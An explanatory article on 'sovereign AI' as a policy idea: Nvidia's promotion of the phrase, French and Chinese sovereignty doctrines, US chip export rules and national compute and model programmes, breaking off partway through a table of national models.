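# "Sovereign AI": Nvidia's phrase for national AI capability and its clash with Bostrom's term

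## What does "sovereign AI" mean, and where did the policy idea come from?

In policy and business, "sovereign AI" means AI computing power, models and data under a nation's control. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a "sovereign" is an AI that acts autonomously in the world to pursue broad and possibly long-range objectives. This usage comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

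Governments and technology companies use "sovereign AI" in the policy sense, which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made common from late 2023. A related term, "AI sovereignty", means the extent to which a state can decide how the AI it depends on is built, run and governed. A country can announce sovereign AI projects that do little to increase its AI sovereignty, even if there are many of them.

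### Who controls a health ministry's chatbot?

Suppose a health ministry offers a chatbot that answers patients' questions about vaccines and prescriptions. It runs on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The model is the program that turns a question into an answer. Its behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers the developer adjusted during training. The data includes the text the developer trained the model on and the medical details patients type in.

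If the ministry rents compute from a foreign cloud company, that company can suspend the account, and its home government can order it to. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), the report of a French parliamentary inquiry, describes a case of this kind in which Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also demand data that an American provider holds abroad, so they could seek patients' questions from such a provider even if the server were in the ministry's own capital. France has faced this problem with its national health data platform, which started on Microsoft's cloud. The report also covers the platform's exit from that cloud.

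If the ministry buys the machines, it no longer has to rent them, but it still depends on a supplier. Singh and Sengupta (2025), two researchers at the consultancy Accenture, point out in *Sovereign AI* that American firms design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. If the supplier refused further sales, the chatbot would keep running on its existing chips, but the ministry could not expand the service or, eventually, replace broken parts.

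The same questions apply to the model. A ministry that sends its queries to a company's servers lets that company log them, withdraw the model, or replace it with a version that answers differently. With open weights, which a developer publishes for others to download, run and adapt, the ministry has its own copy that nobody can recall, and can train it further on national medical guidelines. The copy still retains what the developer trained into it, and the ministry depends on the developer for the next version.

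### The four-part definition

Singh and Sengupta define sovereign AI by four "pillars":

- data: ownership, governance and curation of the data for training and operation;
- compute: chips, servers and national cloud infrastructure;
- models: control over large language models and other general-purpose models;
- norms: the embedding of local languages, values and cultural priorities.

They distinguish data localisation from data sovereignty. A localisation law keeps data on servers inside the country, but a foreign firm may still manage those servers. Data sovereignty, as they define it, also requires control over the technology that stores and processes the data.

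The definition of the last pillar, norms, is the least settled. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four headings but defines "norms" as regulatory standards, safety protocols and ethical guidelines. A chatbot fluent in the national language and attentive to local custom would score well on Singh and Sengupta's version even if no regulator had ever audited it.

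Singh and Sengupta turn the definition into an index. Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1, and sovereignty is the weighted sum S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N. The government chooses the weights, which add up to 1. Spending raises each score, with diminishing returns. The model score also gets a bonus, θ × D × C, because data and compute are of little use for building models without each other. If θ is 0.5, a country with data at 0.8 and compute at 0.2 gains 0.08 from the bonus, while a country with both at 0.5 gains 0.125.

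Singh and Sengupta add a term for openness to foreign technology, which brings benefits that taper off and a risk that grows steadily. They conclude from this that neither isolation nor full openness is usually best. The equations alone do not establish that, because they make complete isolation the best choice whenever the risk is high enough relative to the benefits. Singh and Sengupta do not estimate the values needed to tell whether this is the case for any country.

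A weighted sum also lets strength in one pillar make up for weakness in another, which fits some risks badly. If a foreign company can cut off the ministry's compute, excellent data will not keep the chatbot running. Catherine Mayenobe, deputy chief executive of the French public financial group Caisse des dépôts, similarly said at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2026) that protecting data is pointless if a single link in the digital chain is not sovereign.

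Her own institution nonetheless shows that control comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no label would hide. Mayenobe said 54% of its digital products were French, European or open-source. About 75% of its business applications were French or European, but it depended on outside suppliers for 74% of its infrastructure, and a colleague said it depended entirely on Microsoft for email and collaborative tools.

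Control can also weaken over time. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, further training on user feedback and connections to outside services may introduce foreign dependence into a model that began as a national one. The ministry would need staff who can test each new version and reject it if necessary.

### *Souveraineté numérique* and the French clouds

The idea that a state should control its technology is much older than the current AI boom. In France it is called *souveraineté numérique*, or digital sovereignty, and covers data, networks, software and hardware. *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée*, by the entrepreneur Tariq Krim (2023), presents its history as a loss of industrial capacity. After the Plan Calcul, the state computing programme of 1966, France built the Transpac network and its Minitel terminals, and could deploy mobile, satellite and submarine networks almost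 entirely with its own manufacturers. Later its telecoms and electronics industries shrank, the state handed software work to consultancies, and large companies moved their systems to American clouds.

Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock, made the complaint political in his 2014 book *La souveraineté numérique*. He argued that Americans controlled the internet and that it was draining France of jobs, data, intellectual property and tax revenue. Blandin (2016), in *La nouvelle donne numérique*, quotes his short definition of digital sovereignty as mastery of "our destiny" on computer networks.

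In a later article, *Comment gagner une guerre perdue ?*, Bellanger called France a digital colony and asked what a nation would need to exist online. He looked for a digital counterpart to each part of an ordinary state. Citizens' data, which he treated as one indivisible common good, corresponded to both people and territory, nationally controlled encryption to the border, and the operating system to the law. His seven emergency measures included keeping servers, algorithms and data on national or European soil, placing platforms under national law, and building a national operating system on Linux. He did not want to cut France's network off from others, because he thought open networks always beat closed ones. France could share the code with European and African partners and keep its own encryption keys.

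Officials defined digital sovereignty more broadly. In *Souveraineté numérique et sécurité nationale* (2019), Claire Landais, then head of the French secretariat for defence and national security, and her adviser Julien Barnu described it as the capacity to remain masters of "our choices and our values" in a digitised society. AI sovereignty now means something close to this.

By then France had tried to buy some of the missing capacity. Its Andromède project set aside €150 million of state money for a shared cloud service. According to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*, the French companies the state had called on could not agree, so they split the money. Orange and Thales created Cloudwatt, and SFR and Bull created Numergy. *Sovereign cloud*, by the French cloud vendor Cloud Temple, puts the state's stake at €75 million in each. The two ventures had promised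 combined sales of nearly €1 billion for 2017, but Cloudwatt reported €2 million for 2014.

In March 2015 Orange bought out its partners in Cloudwatt, including the state's 33.3%. The government promised continued investment in Numergy and said that Numergy's offer was based on keeping data in France (Direction générale des Entreprises, *L'Etat annonce l'acquisition par Orange de sa participation dans Cloudwatt*, 2015). Too few customers cared enough about where their data was kept to leave the larger providers. Cloudwatt's end was awkward for a sovereign venture, because Maleval reported that its customers were to move to an Orange service developed with the Chinese company Huawei (*Cloudwatt to Close Service in February 2020*, 2019).

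The mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani applied the argument to AI in March 2018. His report to the government, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, treated AI as a question of French and European independence from American and Chinese companies. Villani recommended sharing data more widely, giving public researchers more computing power, and concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence. The report already contained much of what governments now call "sovereign AI".

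The approach to the cloud changed in 2020, when France and Germany launched Gaia-X to link many providers through common rules on data, transparency and interoperability instead of financing a national champion. Gaia-X then admitted the large American and Chinese cloud companies as members, which critics said defeated its purpose. Common rules can make it easier for customers to leave a foreign provider, but that provider is still subject to the laws of its home country. France has also failed to persuade the rest of the EU to include sovereignty in the planned European security certificate for cloud services, according to testimony to the Assemblée nationale on a report by France's Court of Accounts.

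### Chinese cyber sovereignty

China bases its doctrine on jurisdiction. In a June 2010 white paper, *The Internet in China*, the State Council Information Office declared that the internet within Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty and that other countries should respect this. The paper also listed kinds of content that nobody may spread, such as material that subverts state power or undermines national unity.

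At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, Xi Jinping presented cyber sovereignty as a principle for all states. He argued that each country has the right to choose how to develop and regulate its own internet, and to take part in global internet governance as an equal. He also opposed "cyber hegemony" and interference in other countries' internal affairs.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 applies the same language to AI. It calls on suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in another country's affairs. It also objects to technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. These objections concern access to productive capacity.

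Controlling content and networks differs from owning productive capacity. A government can block a foreign chatbot without being able to build one, or own a large data centre without restricting online speech. In practice the two overlap. China has spent heavily on its chip industry, and its barriers to foreign internet companies also sheltered domestic ones. Bellanger counted power over content as a mark of sovereignty, contrasting France's failure to get a jihadist death list removed from Telegram with Russia's success in blocking LinkedIn.

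### Hogarth's "AI Nationalism"

In June 2018 the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism*, predicted that progress in machine learning would produce a new kind of geopolitics. He argued that machine learning can affect almost every sector, so a lead in it may bring economic strength, military advantage and faster science. He noted that the seven companies that dominated the field were all American or Chinese. Other countries, he argued, would lose jobs to automation without being able to tax the firms that profited, and might become dependent on whichever country supplied their software. He expected governments to intervene to avoid this, their rivals to respond, and the resulting race to speed up AI development.

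Hogarth listed nine policies, roughly from most to least common. The list starts with funding research and ends with blocking foreign takeovers, investment and partnerships, and then nationalisation. He expected much more activity at the interventionist end.

Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought for £400 million in 2014, before the lab's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at Go. He thought Britain would have been better off had DeepMind stayed independent, though he granted that Google had been an excellent owner and that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, or might even reverse it. He favoured a defensive "AI patriotism" for smaller countries as a stage on the way to AI as a global public good, but did not welcome nationalism as such.

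He has been largely right about takeovers. Since January 2022 Britain has required buyers to notify the government of acquisitions in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, and since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. But nationalisation has not followed. Britain never reclaimed DeepMind, and Google merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023.

Hogarth was wrong in one of his most specific forecasts, that competition with China would keep Washington from bringing antitrust cases against Google and Amazon. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

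He was right that leading laboratories would publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety.

Hogarth thought state spending would grow enormously. Syed and colleagues count over $200 billion in state-led commitments across the Global South between 2024 and 2026, but that figure is based on announcements, and some of the projects depend on private companies. Hogarth also believed that countries such as Germany, Singapore or Canada could compete "head to head" on compute, because the leading companies' costs were then only hundreds of millions of dollars. But in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made more than $300 billion in capital investments, most of it tied to AI.

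### Influence and resemblance

Hogarth's influence on the label "AI nationalism" is documented. An essay for the AI Now Institute cites him for the idea, and the institute's later *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) surveys national industrial policies under that name. A documented link from any of the three traditions to the phrase "sovereign AI" is harder to find.

The French and European line has the closest connection to the phrase. Singh and Sengupta use Gaia-X as an example and cite academic work on digital sovereignty, though their references include neither Bellanger nor Hogarth. A speaker at a 2026 hearing of the Assemblée nationale linked the two ideas directly, arguing that there can be no sovereign AI without a trusted cloud. Both connections date from after Huang had spread the phrase, so they cannot show where it came from. The Chinese case is only a resemblance. The 2023 initiative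 includes a call for AI suppliers to respect sovereignty, and it appeared at about the time the phrase was catching on.

The investor Matt Clifford also links Hogarth's essay to British policy. When the essay came out, he called it a must-read in *Matt's Thoughts In Between* and took up Hogarth's worry about "AI client states". In January 2025, Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan for the British government recommended a new unit named UK Sovereign AI. The phrase had been in use for more than a year by then, so he may not have taken it from the essay.

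## Why does Nvidia sell sovereign AI, and what does Washington allow?

Huang spread the phrase, but he was not the first technology executive to make the case. *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, credits an earlier call to Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive. Krishna said every country should have "some sovereign capability" in AI, including large language models, and encouraged India to set up national computing centres and common data sets. CNAS did not date the remark, and the wording only comes close to "sovereign AI". According to Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, an explainer on Nvidia's website, the company had also courted governments since 2019 through a programme called AI Nations.

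In November 2023 Huang told a Paris conference that every country and region needed to build its own sovereign AI (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*). He and his finance chief, Colette Kress, used the phrase with investors the same month. In Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* for that quarter, the company describes sovereign AI infrastructure as a "multi-billion dollar opportunity" over the next few years. Its examples were the French cloud company Scaleway and India, where Nvidia was working with the government and with Infosys, Reliance and Tata.

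Nvidia had a reason to look for new buyers because Washington had restricted sales of its best chips to China. China had once supplied about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In *Nvidia Earnings*, an analysis for the research firm Morningstar, Colello described that share as far lower after the restrictions.

### Huang's argument

Huang made his fullest case for sovereign AI in February 2024 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, in conversation with Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. According to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's account of the event, Huang argued that AI trained on a country's data captures its culture, history and common sense. He said that since the country owns the data, it should also own the production of its intelligence. When Al Olama asked what he would do as the leader of a developing nation, Huang said he would first turn the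 country's language and cultural data into its own large language model. He called building the infrastructure "not that costly" and "also not that hard".

He had made an economic version of the argument to investors. According to VentureBeat, he said countries could not afford to export their knowledge and culture for somebody else to "resell AI back to them".

The claim about culture has some merit. VentureBeat gives the example of Chernobyl, which Ukrainians spell "Chornobyl", and a model trained on little Ukrainian writing may well use the Russian form. But the remedy is better training data, which doesn't require a country to own the model. A foreign developer can train on Ukrainian text, or a Ukrainian team can adapt a foreign model with open weights. Meinhardt and colleagues found that companies selling localised models still rely heavily on adapting American ones.

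Huang talks about owning data as if it were a raw material like ore, but copying data does not use it up. A foreign company can train on a country's public web pages without depleting them, and building a domestic data centre does not stop it. Huang's argument is stronger for material that is not online, such as the digitised collections of national libraries, which he also mentioned, because a government can decide who gets access to it. The government may also trade that access, as Iceland did when it worked with OpenAI on preserving its language.

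Neither point explains why the machines should be inside the country. When VentureBeat asked Huang about this, he talked again about keeping data from others. At the time, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, was operating supercomputers in the United States. A better reason for building at home is legal, because a foreign government can more easily seize equipment, or order its operator to switch it off, when the equipment is on that government's territory.

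Whether the project is "not that costly" depends on what a country wants. Many governments could adapt an open model to a national language, but Meinhardt and colleagues judge that most countries cannot feasibly build a model that competes with the best in the world. The hardware for a data centre of a given power capacity has also become more expensive. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data-centre capacity had grown from roughly $18 billion to $40 billion in three generations of chips. At the latest rate, a modest 10-megawatt site would bring Nvidia about $400 million, and the country would also have to pay for electricity and staff. But each new generation does far more computing per unit of power, so the price of a given amount of computing has fallen.

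### Nvidia's sovereign revenue

Nvidia repeatedly raised its forecasts for sovereign AI revenue. In May 2024 it said this revenue could approach "high single-digit billions" that year, up from nothing the year before, according to its *Earnings Call Transcript*. By August the forecast was "low double-digit billions", Quartz reported. Colello thought this revenue might last longer than other sales because it would not depend on governments making money from AI. A year later Nvidia expected more than $20 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026.

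The result beat that forecast as well. Kress said in February 2026 that the sovereign business had more than tripled to over $30 billion, according to Nvidia. That was about 14% of the year's total revenue of $215.9 billion (Nvidia, 2026). She expected sovereign sales to grow at least as fast as the overall AI infrastructure market, on the assumption that countries will spend on AI in proportion to their GDP.

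Nvidia has reported sovereign revenue for fiscal 2027 as growth rates instead of dollar amounts. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said it had risen more than 80% in a year, about as fast as total revenue. In the next quarter, which ended in July 2026, it grew 35% from the previous quarter and more than tripled from a year earlier, while total revenue roughly doubled. These rates are a little hard to reconcile. If "more than 80%" means between 80% and 90%, either sovereign revenue fell by about 15% or more between the same two quarters of 2025, or Nvidia has changed what it counts.

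Kress said customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom drove most of the fiscal 2026 sovereign AI figure, though these customers were not necessarily governments. By August 2026 she was attributing the growth mainly to regional "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. Her examples included Firebird in Armenia, Yotta and Neysa in India, and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia.

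Neoclouds rent computing power to any paying customer, including the American cloud giants when they run short. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft from a data centre in New Jersey. If Nvidia counts sales to such companies as sovereign, the total includes computing power that no government directs. The $30 billion is good evidence of demand from outside the largest American companies, but a poor measure of how much AI nations control.

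Nvidia wants these buyers for more than the immediate sales. In early 2026 the five largest cloud companies accounted for a little over half of its data-centre revenue, and several of them design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Most countries and regional clouds have no plans to do so. Countries can also provide land and power, which the largest cloud companies struggle to get. Kress told investors that a country can allocate both to a local cloud company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler" (a very large cloud company).

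Nvidia also helps its customers borrow. Under an arrangement Kress described in August 2026, it promises to pay for part of a new data centre's capacity, which reassures lenders. In return, it takes a share of the rental revenue above the amount it promised. She said Nvidia gets "paid twice". A neocloud that presents itself as a national champion may therefore owe part of its income to its American supplier for years.

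Huang took the pitch around Europe in October 2026. Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's global power play*, reported roughly $10 billion of Nvidia investments in Europe. On the tour, Huang announced stakes in four French and five British startups, unveiled a supercomputer in Sweden and urged Germany's chancellor to hold back on regulation. In Berlin, the company launched a "sovereign" package combining its chips with a new family of open-weight models. Basu also reported that investors worry Nvidia is financing purchases of its own products, which makes it hard to tell how much demand would remain without its money.

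### What the vendors offer

Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, surveyed the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI. They concluded that these products increase domestic control over data and computing, but more often change the form of a country's dependence on the vendors than end it. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and AWS have funded the institute, and one of the four researchers, James Landay, is a consultant to Google. The researchers relied on public announcements, so their counts show what companies have advertised, not what is running.

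Nvidia's main product is the "AI factory", its name for a data centre built to train and run AI models. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found AI factories built or planned with Nvidia's support in 25 countries. Nvidia's own figure of nearly 40 countries covers its AI infrastructure in general. The usual partner is a national telecoms operator, such as Ooredoo in Qatar or Telconet in Ecuador, which runs the site and keeps the data in the country. Leaving Nvidia is expensive, because software written for its chips needs extensive rewriting to run on rival chips such as AMD's.

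The cloud companies sell several degrees of separation. With the least separation, the American company still owns and runs everything, but customers can hold their own encryption keys. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that American law still reaches them. France has stronger arrangements. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, runs one on Microsoft's. This puts a French operator between the data and an American court. Some military and intelligence customers buy systems with no connection to the vendor's global network, though Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that even these are always completely separate.

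OpenAI does not offer ownership. Through OpenAI for Countries, which had 18 initiatives under way in June 2026, it adapts its models to local needs and sometimes helps finance local data centres, but customers cannot inspect or retrain the models independently. OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread democratic AI, although its first major partner for data centres abroad was the UAE, which Freedom House rates "not free". OpenAI also chose to shelve its British data-centre project, and the British government had no means of making it continue.

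Buying from a smaller local company does not solve the problem either, because every such company that Meinhardt and colleagues looked at had some notable foreign dependence, often on Nvidia's chips. They recommend that governments stop treating sovereignty as a goal in itself and choose the products that leave them the most options, especially open-weight models.

### The edited web pages

During 2026 Nvidia removed the phrase "sovereign AI" from some of its pages. In December 2025 its post about the Dubai speech was titled "NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". By 22 August 2026 Nvidia had changed the title to "NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs AI". It had also replaced "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country" where the post paraphrased Huang, but left his direct quotations unchanged.

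Nvidia's explainer *What Is Sovereign AI?* was still online in March 2026. By July, Nvidia had published *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, which repeats much of the explainer without the phrase "sovereign AI". One smaller change is that the opening sentence now describes nations as investing in infrastructure partly to "protect and use their data" rather than to "control their own data". The newer page still recommends AI clouds that are locally owned, operated and governed.

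Nvidia gives no reason for the edits on these pages. It still uses the phrase. Kress reported on "sovereign AI" to investors on 26 August, and the company used the word again in Berlin. Kate Edwards, a consultant on geopolitics in the games industry, had told VentureBeat that "sovereignty" was a dangerous word for AI because of its links to nationalism, but nothing connects her criticism to the changes.

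### The AI Diffusion Rule

A country can buy Nvidia's best chips only if the US government allows the sale. From October 2023 exporters needed a licence to send them to dozens of countries besides China, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. The UAE already needed this permission when Huang told his Dubai audience that the infrastructure was not that hard. Kazakhstan waited a long time for the chips for its first supercomputer, which Meinhardt and colleagues attribute to these controls.

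In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country was capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, individual companies could win approval for larger amounts, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap.

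The rule also required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and to put no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. Exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models would also need a licence, but open weights were exempt.

India, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states were all in the middle group. Lee had presented India and Singapore as examples of sovereign AI under way. Under the rule, Washington would have decided how large those programmes could become.

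The security case starts with diversion, since chips sold to a third country can and do end up in China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country over the internet, which controls on shipments alone do not catch. Supporters of the rule also had the broader aim of keeping the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries, which country caps serve even when the buyer is honest. The most capable models will then probably be trained there, where the American government has more say over who uses them and how well their owners guard the weights.

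Nvidia objected on the day of the announcement. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and said officials had drafted it in secret. He argued that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The point about gaming computers was a weak objection to the caps, which were aimed at quantities of tens of thousands of chips.

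In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The older licence requirements remained, so sales to the Gulf states still needed US approval.

### The Gulf deals

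President Trump visited the Gulf the same week, and Nvidia announced that it would sell 18,000 of its GB300 chips to Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. They were the first part of an order for several hundred thousand chips over five years. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 would build it, and OpenAI and its partners would use one gigawatt for Stargate UAE.

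Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to tighten its rules against diversion and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Under those terms, American companies would own most of the computing power located in the UAE.

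Chip exports lagged behind the announcements. The Commerce Department did not authorise sales to the two Gulf companies themselves until November 2025, when it allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of the yearly share that Reuters had described, and the authorisation did not guarantee delivery. Still, because a GB300 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, each company's allowance was larger than the abandoned rule's basic cap for an entire country.

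Washington has loosened its controls on China as well. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia sold some of its older H200 chips to customers based there under American licences, though these sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

### The American AI exports programme

A July 2025 executive order made AI exports a goal of American policy. It directed the Commerce Department to assemble "full-stack" packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of American companies would sell these packages abroad with federal financing and diplomatic support.

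The administration then adopted its customers' vocabulary. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said "real AI sovereignty" meant "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) adds that he urged countries to aim for strategic autonomy and rapid adoption rather than full self-sufficiency. He also rejected global governance of AI.

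By this definition, a country can be sovereign while buying everything from American companies, provided it owns what it buys and puts it to good use. The definition omits whether the country could replace its supplier or carry on if Washington refused the next licence, but a country's AI sovereignty depends on both.

Kratsios also offered partners more than equipment. A National Champions Initiative is to include their leading AI companies in the American packages, which let countries keep sensitive data at home. A new branch of the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers to help bring AI into public services, and the Treasury is starting a World Bank fund for countries that struggle to afford AI. For a government with little money and few engineers, this help may be worth more than theoretical independence.

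The case for exporting depends mainly on whether buyers could get good chips from China instead. If they could, Nvidia would lose the sale after an American refusal, and the buyer would be tied to Chinese technology. Otherwise the buyer would have to wait, and Washington would keep its leverage. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for use in China. That suggested Huawei would have few to sell to the Gulf or anyone else, though a forecast for 2025 is a weak guide to later years.

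A second argument, that exports pay for American research, is less persuasive while chips are scarce. Kress said in August 2026 that Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, the end of its fiscal 2028. For now, Nvidia can sell in Texas the chips it cannot sell in Riyadh. Exports could still matter in the longer term, because a country that builds its systems around Nvidia's software is likely to keep buying.

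American control extends to models as well as chips. In mid-2026 the government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals its newest models. Such an order can take effect within hours, unlike the refusal of a chip licence. A country that had bought an AI factory would then need open weights or its own model to keep using the factory.

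## How much control do national compute and model programmes give?

A country's control over its AI chips depends on more than where they are located. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and partner institutions, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide compute sovereignty into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

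### Location, operator and chip designer

The Oxford researchers counted the "cloud regions", or clusters of connected data centres, of nine companies that rent computing to the public: three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). The nine companies have about 70% of the world market, though the European firms are small and were included because they are important in their home markets. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes how researchers read the companies' websites and customer menus and record which AI chips a customer can order in each place.

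ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries, offered AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips suited to running finished ones. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with an AI region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

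On location alone, the United States and China have little more than a third of the total. The other two tests show much more concentration. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI regions run by their own companies, and only the first two had domestic chip suppliers. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports from the study that American chipmakers power over 95% of the world's AI accelerators. That overstates the finding, because the researchers recorded what was on offer and did not count chips, so a site with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 50,000. An updated version of the database, run by the OECD, has the same limit and also puts Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, in the same top tier as the far newer B300.

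The count also leaves out small local cloud companies, private clusters and government supercomputers, which is where many national programmes put their money.

The three answers can differ within a single project, as the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud shows. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, includes it. The data centre is in the emirate, and the project's backers promise that sensitive government data will stay there. But Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud, and its more than 4,000 AI chips come from Nvidia. Abu Dhabi's own G42 provides underlying infrastructure, which the emirate would still have if Oracle left. However, someone would have to rebuild the cloud service, and Nvidia would still design the next chips.

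### Britain, Canada and India

Britain's public AI computers do better on the second test. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened fully in July 2025. The University of Cambridge runs Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel chips. In January 2026 the government announced another £36 million for the Cambridge site. No foreign cloud company can suspend a researcher's account on these machines, but both universities still depend on American chip designers and American server makers (HPE and Dell).

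The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, launched in April 2026, backs British AI companies, so it will mainly affect who owns them and where they grow. A British company may still train its models on rented American machines, and a foreign company may later try to buy it, as Google bought DeepMind, though the government can now review such a sale.

Canada committed C$2 billion over five years to its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in 2024. Up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for private data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing. The November 2025 budget set out a further C$925.6 million for large-scale public infrastructure, C$800 million of it from money the government had already set aside. The first large award went to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. It received up to C$240 million to buy computing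 from a new Ontario data centre operated by CoreWeave, an American company. The subsidy helped a Canadian developer and put chips on Canadian soil, but it did not give Canada a domestic operator. The planned public infrastructure might, though at the time of the budget it had only been allocated funding.

India has delivered more. Singh and Sengupta put the budget of its IndiaAI Mission at about 10,000 crore rupees, or $1.14 billion, and Syed and colleagues count 34,381 chips across 14 cloud providers. At the Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the government reported a total of more than 38,000 chips and promised another 20,000. It pays companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks to rent the chips to researchers and startups at a subsidised price, and does not own most of them itself.

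Many of those companies are Indian, so much of the programme meets the ownership test. The Oxford study understates India's position because none of them is among the nine providers it covers. The chips are still foreign, mostly from Nvidia, with some from AMD and others. India had 11 projects in the index by mid-2026, more than any other country, according to CNAS (2026). The number of projects is a poor guide to India's share of the money, because the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed.

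### Four national models

A government that cannot design chips may still be able to control a model. CNAS tracks about 63 government-backed model projects. Across all the projects it tracks, 21 train a model from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Most others adapt an existing open-weight model, and 14 of the 25 that name their base model use Meta's Llama.

The four models below cover most of the range. The results date from between September 2025 and January 2026 and come from the developers.

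| Model | Owner | Base model | Training hardware | Weights | Results in local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 Arabic (UAE) | Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi state body | Falcon-H1, trained from scratch | Nvidia H100 | Open, with conditions on use | About 75% on a leading Arabic test suite, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | Mistral AI, a private company | None; trained from scratch | About 3,000 Nvidia H200s | Open; some other Mistral models are closed | Level with the best open chat models in general use, with strong results outside English and Chinese |
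| SEA-LION v4, Qwen version (Singapore) | AI Singapore, a state-funded programme | Alibaba's Qwen3 32B | Nvidia | Open | First among open models under 200 billion parameters on AI Singapore's own test of Southeast Asian languages |
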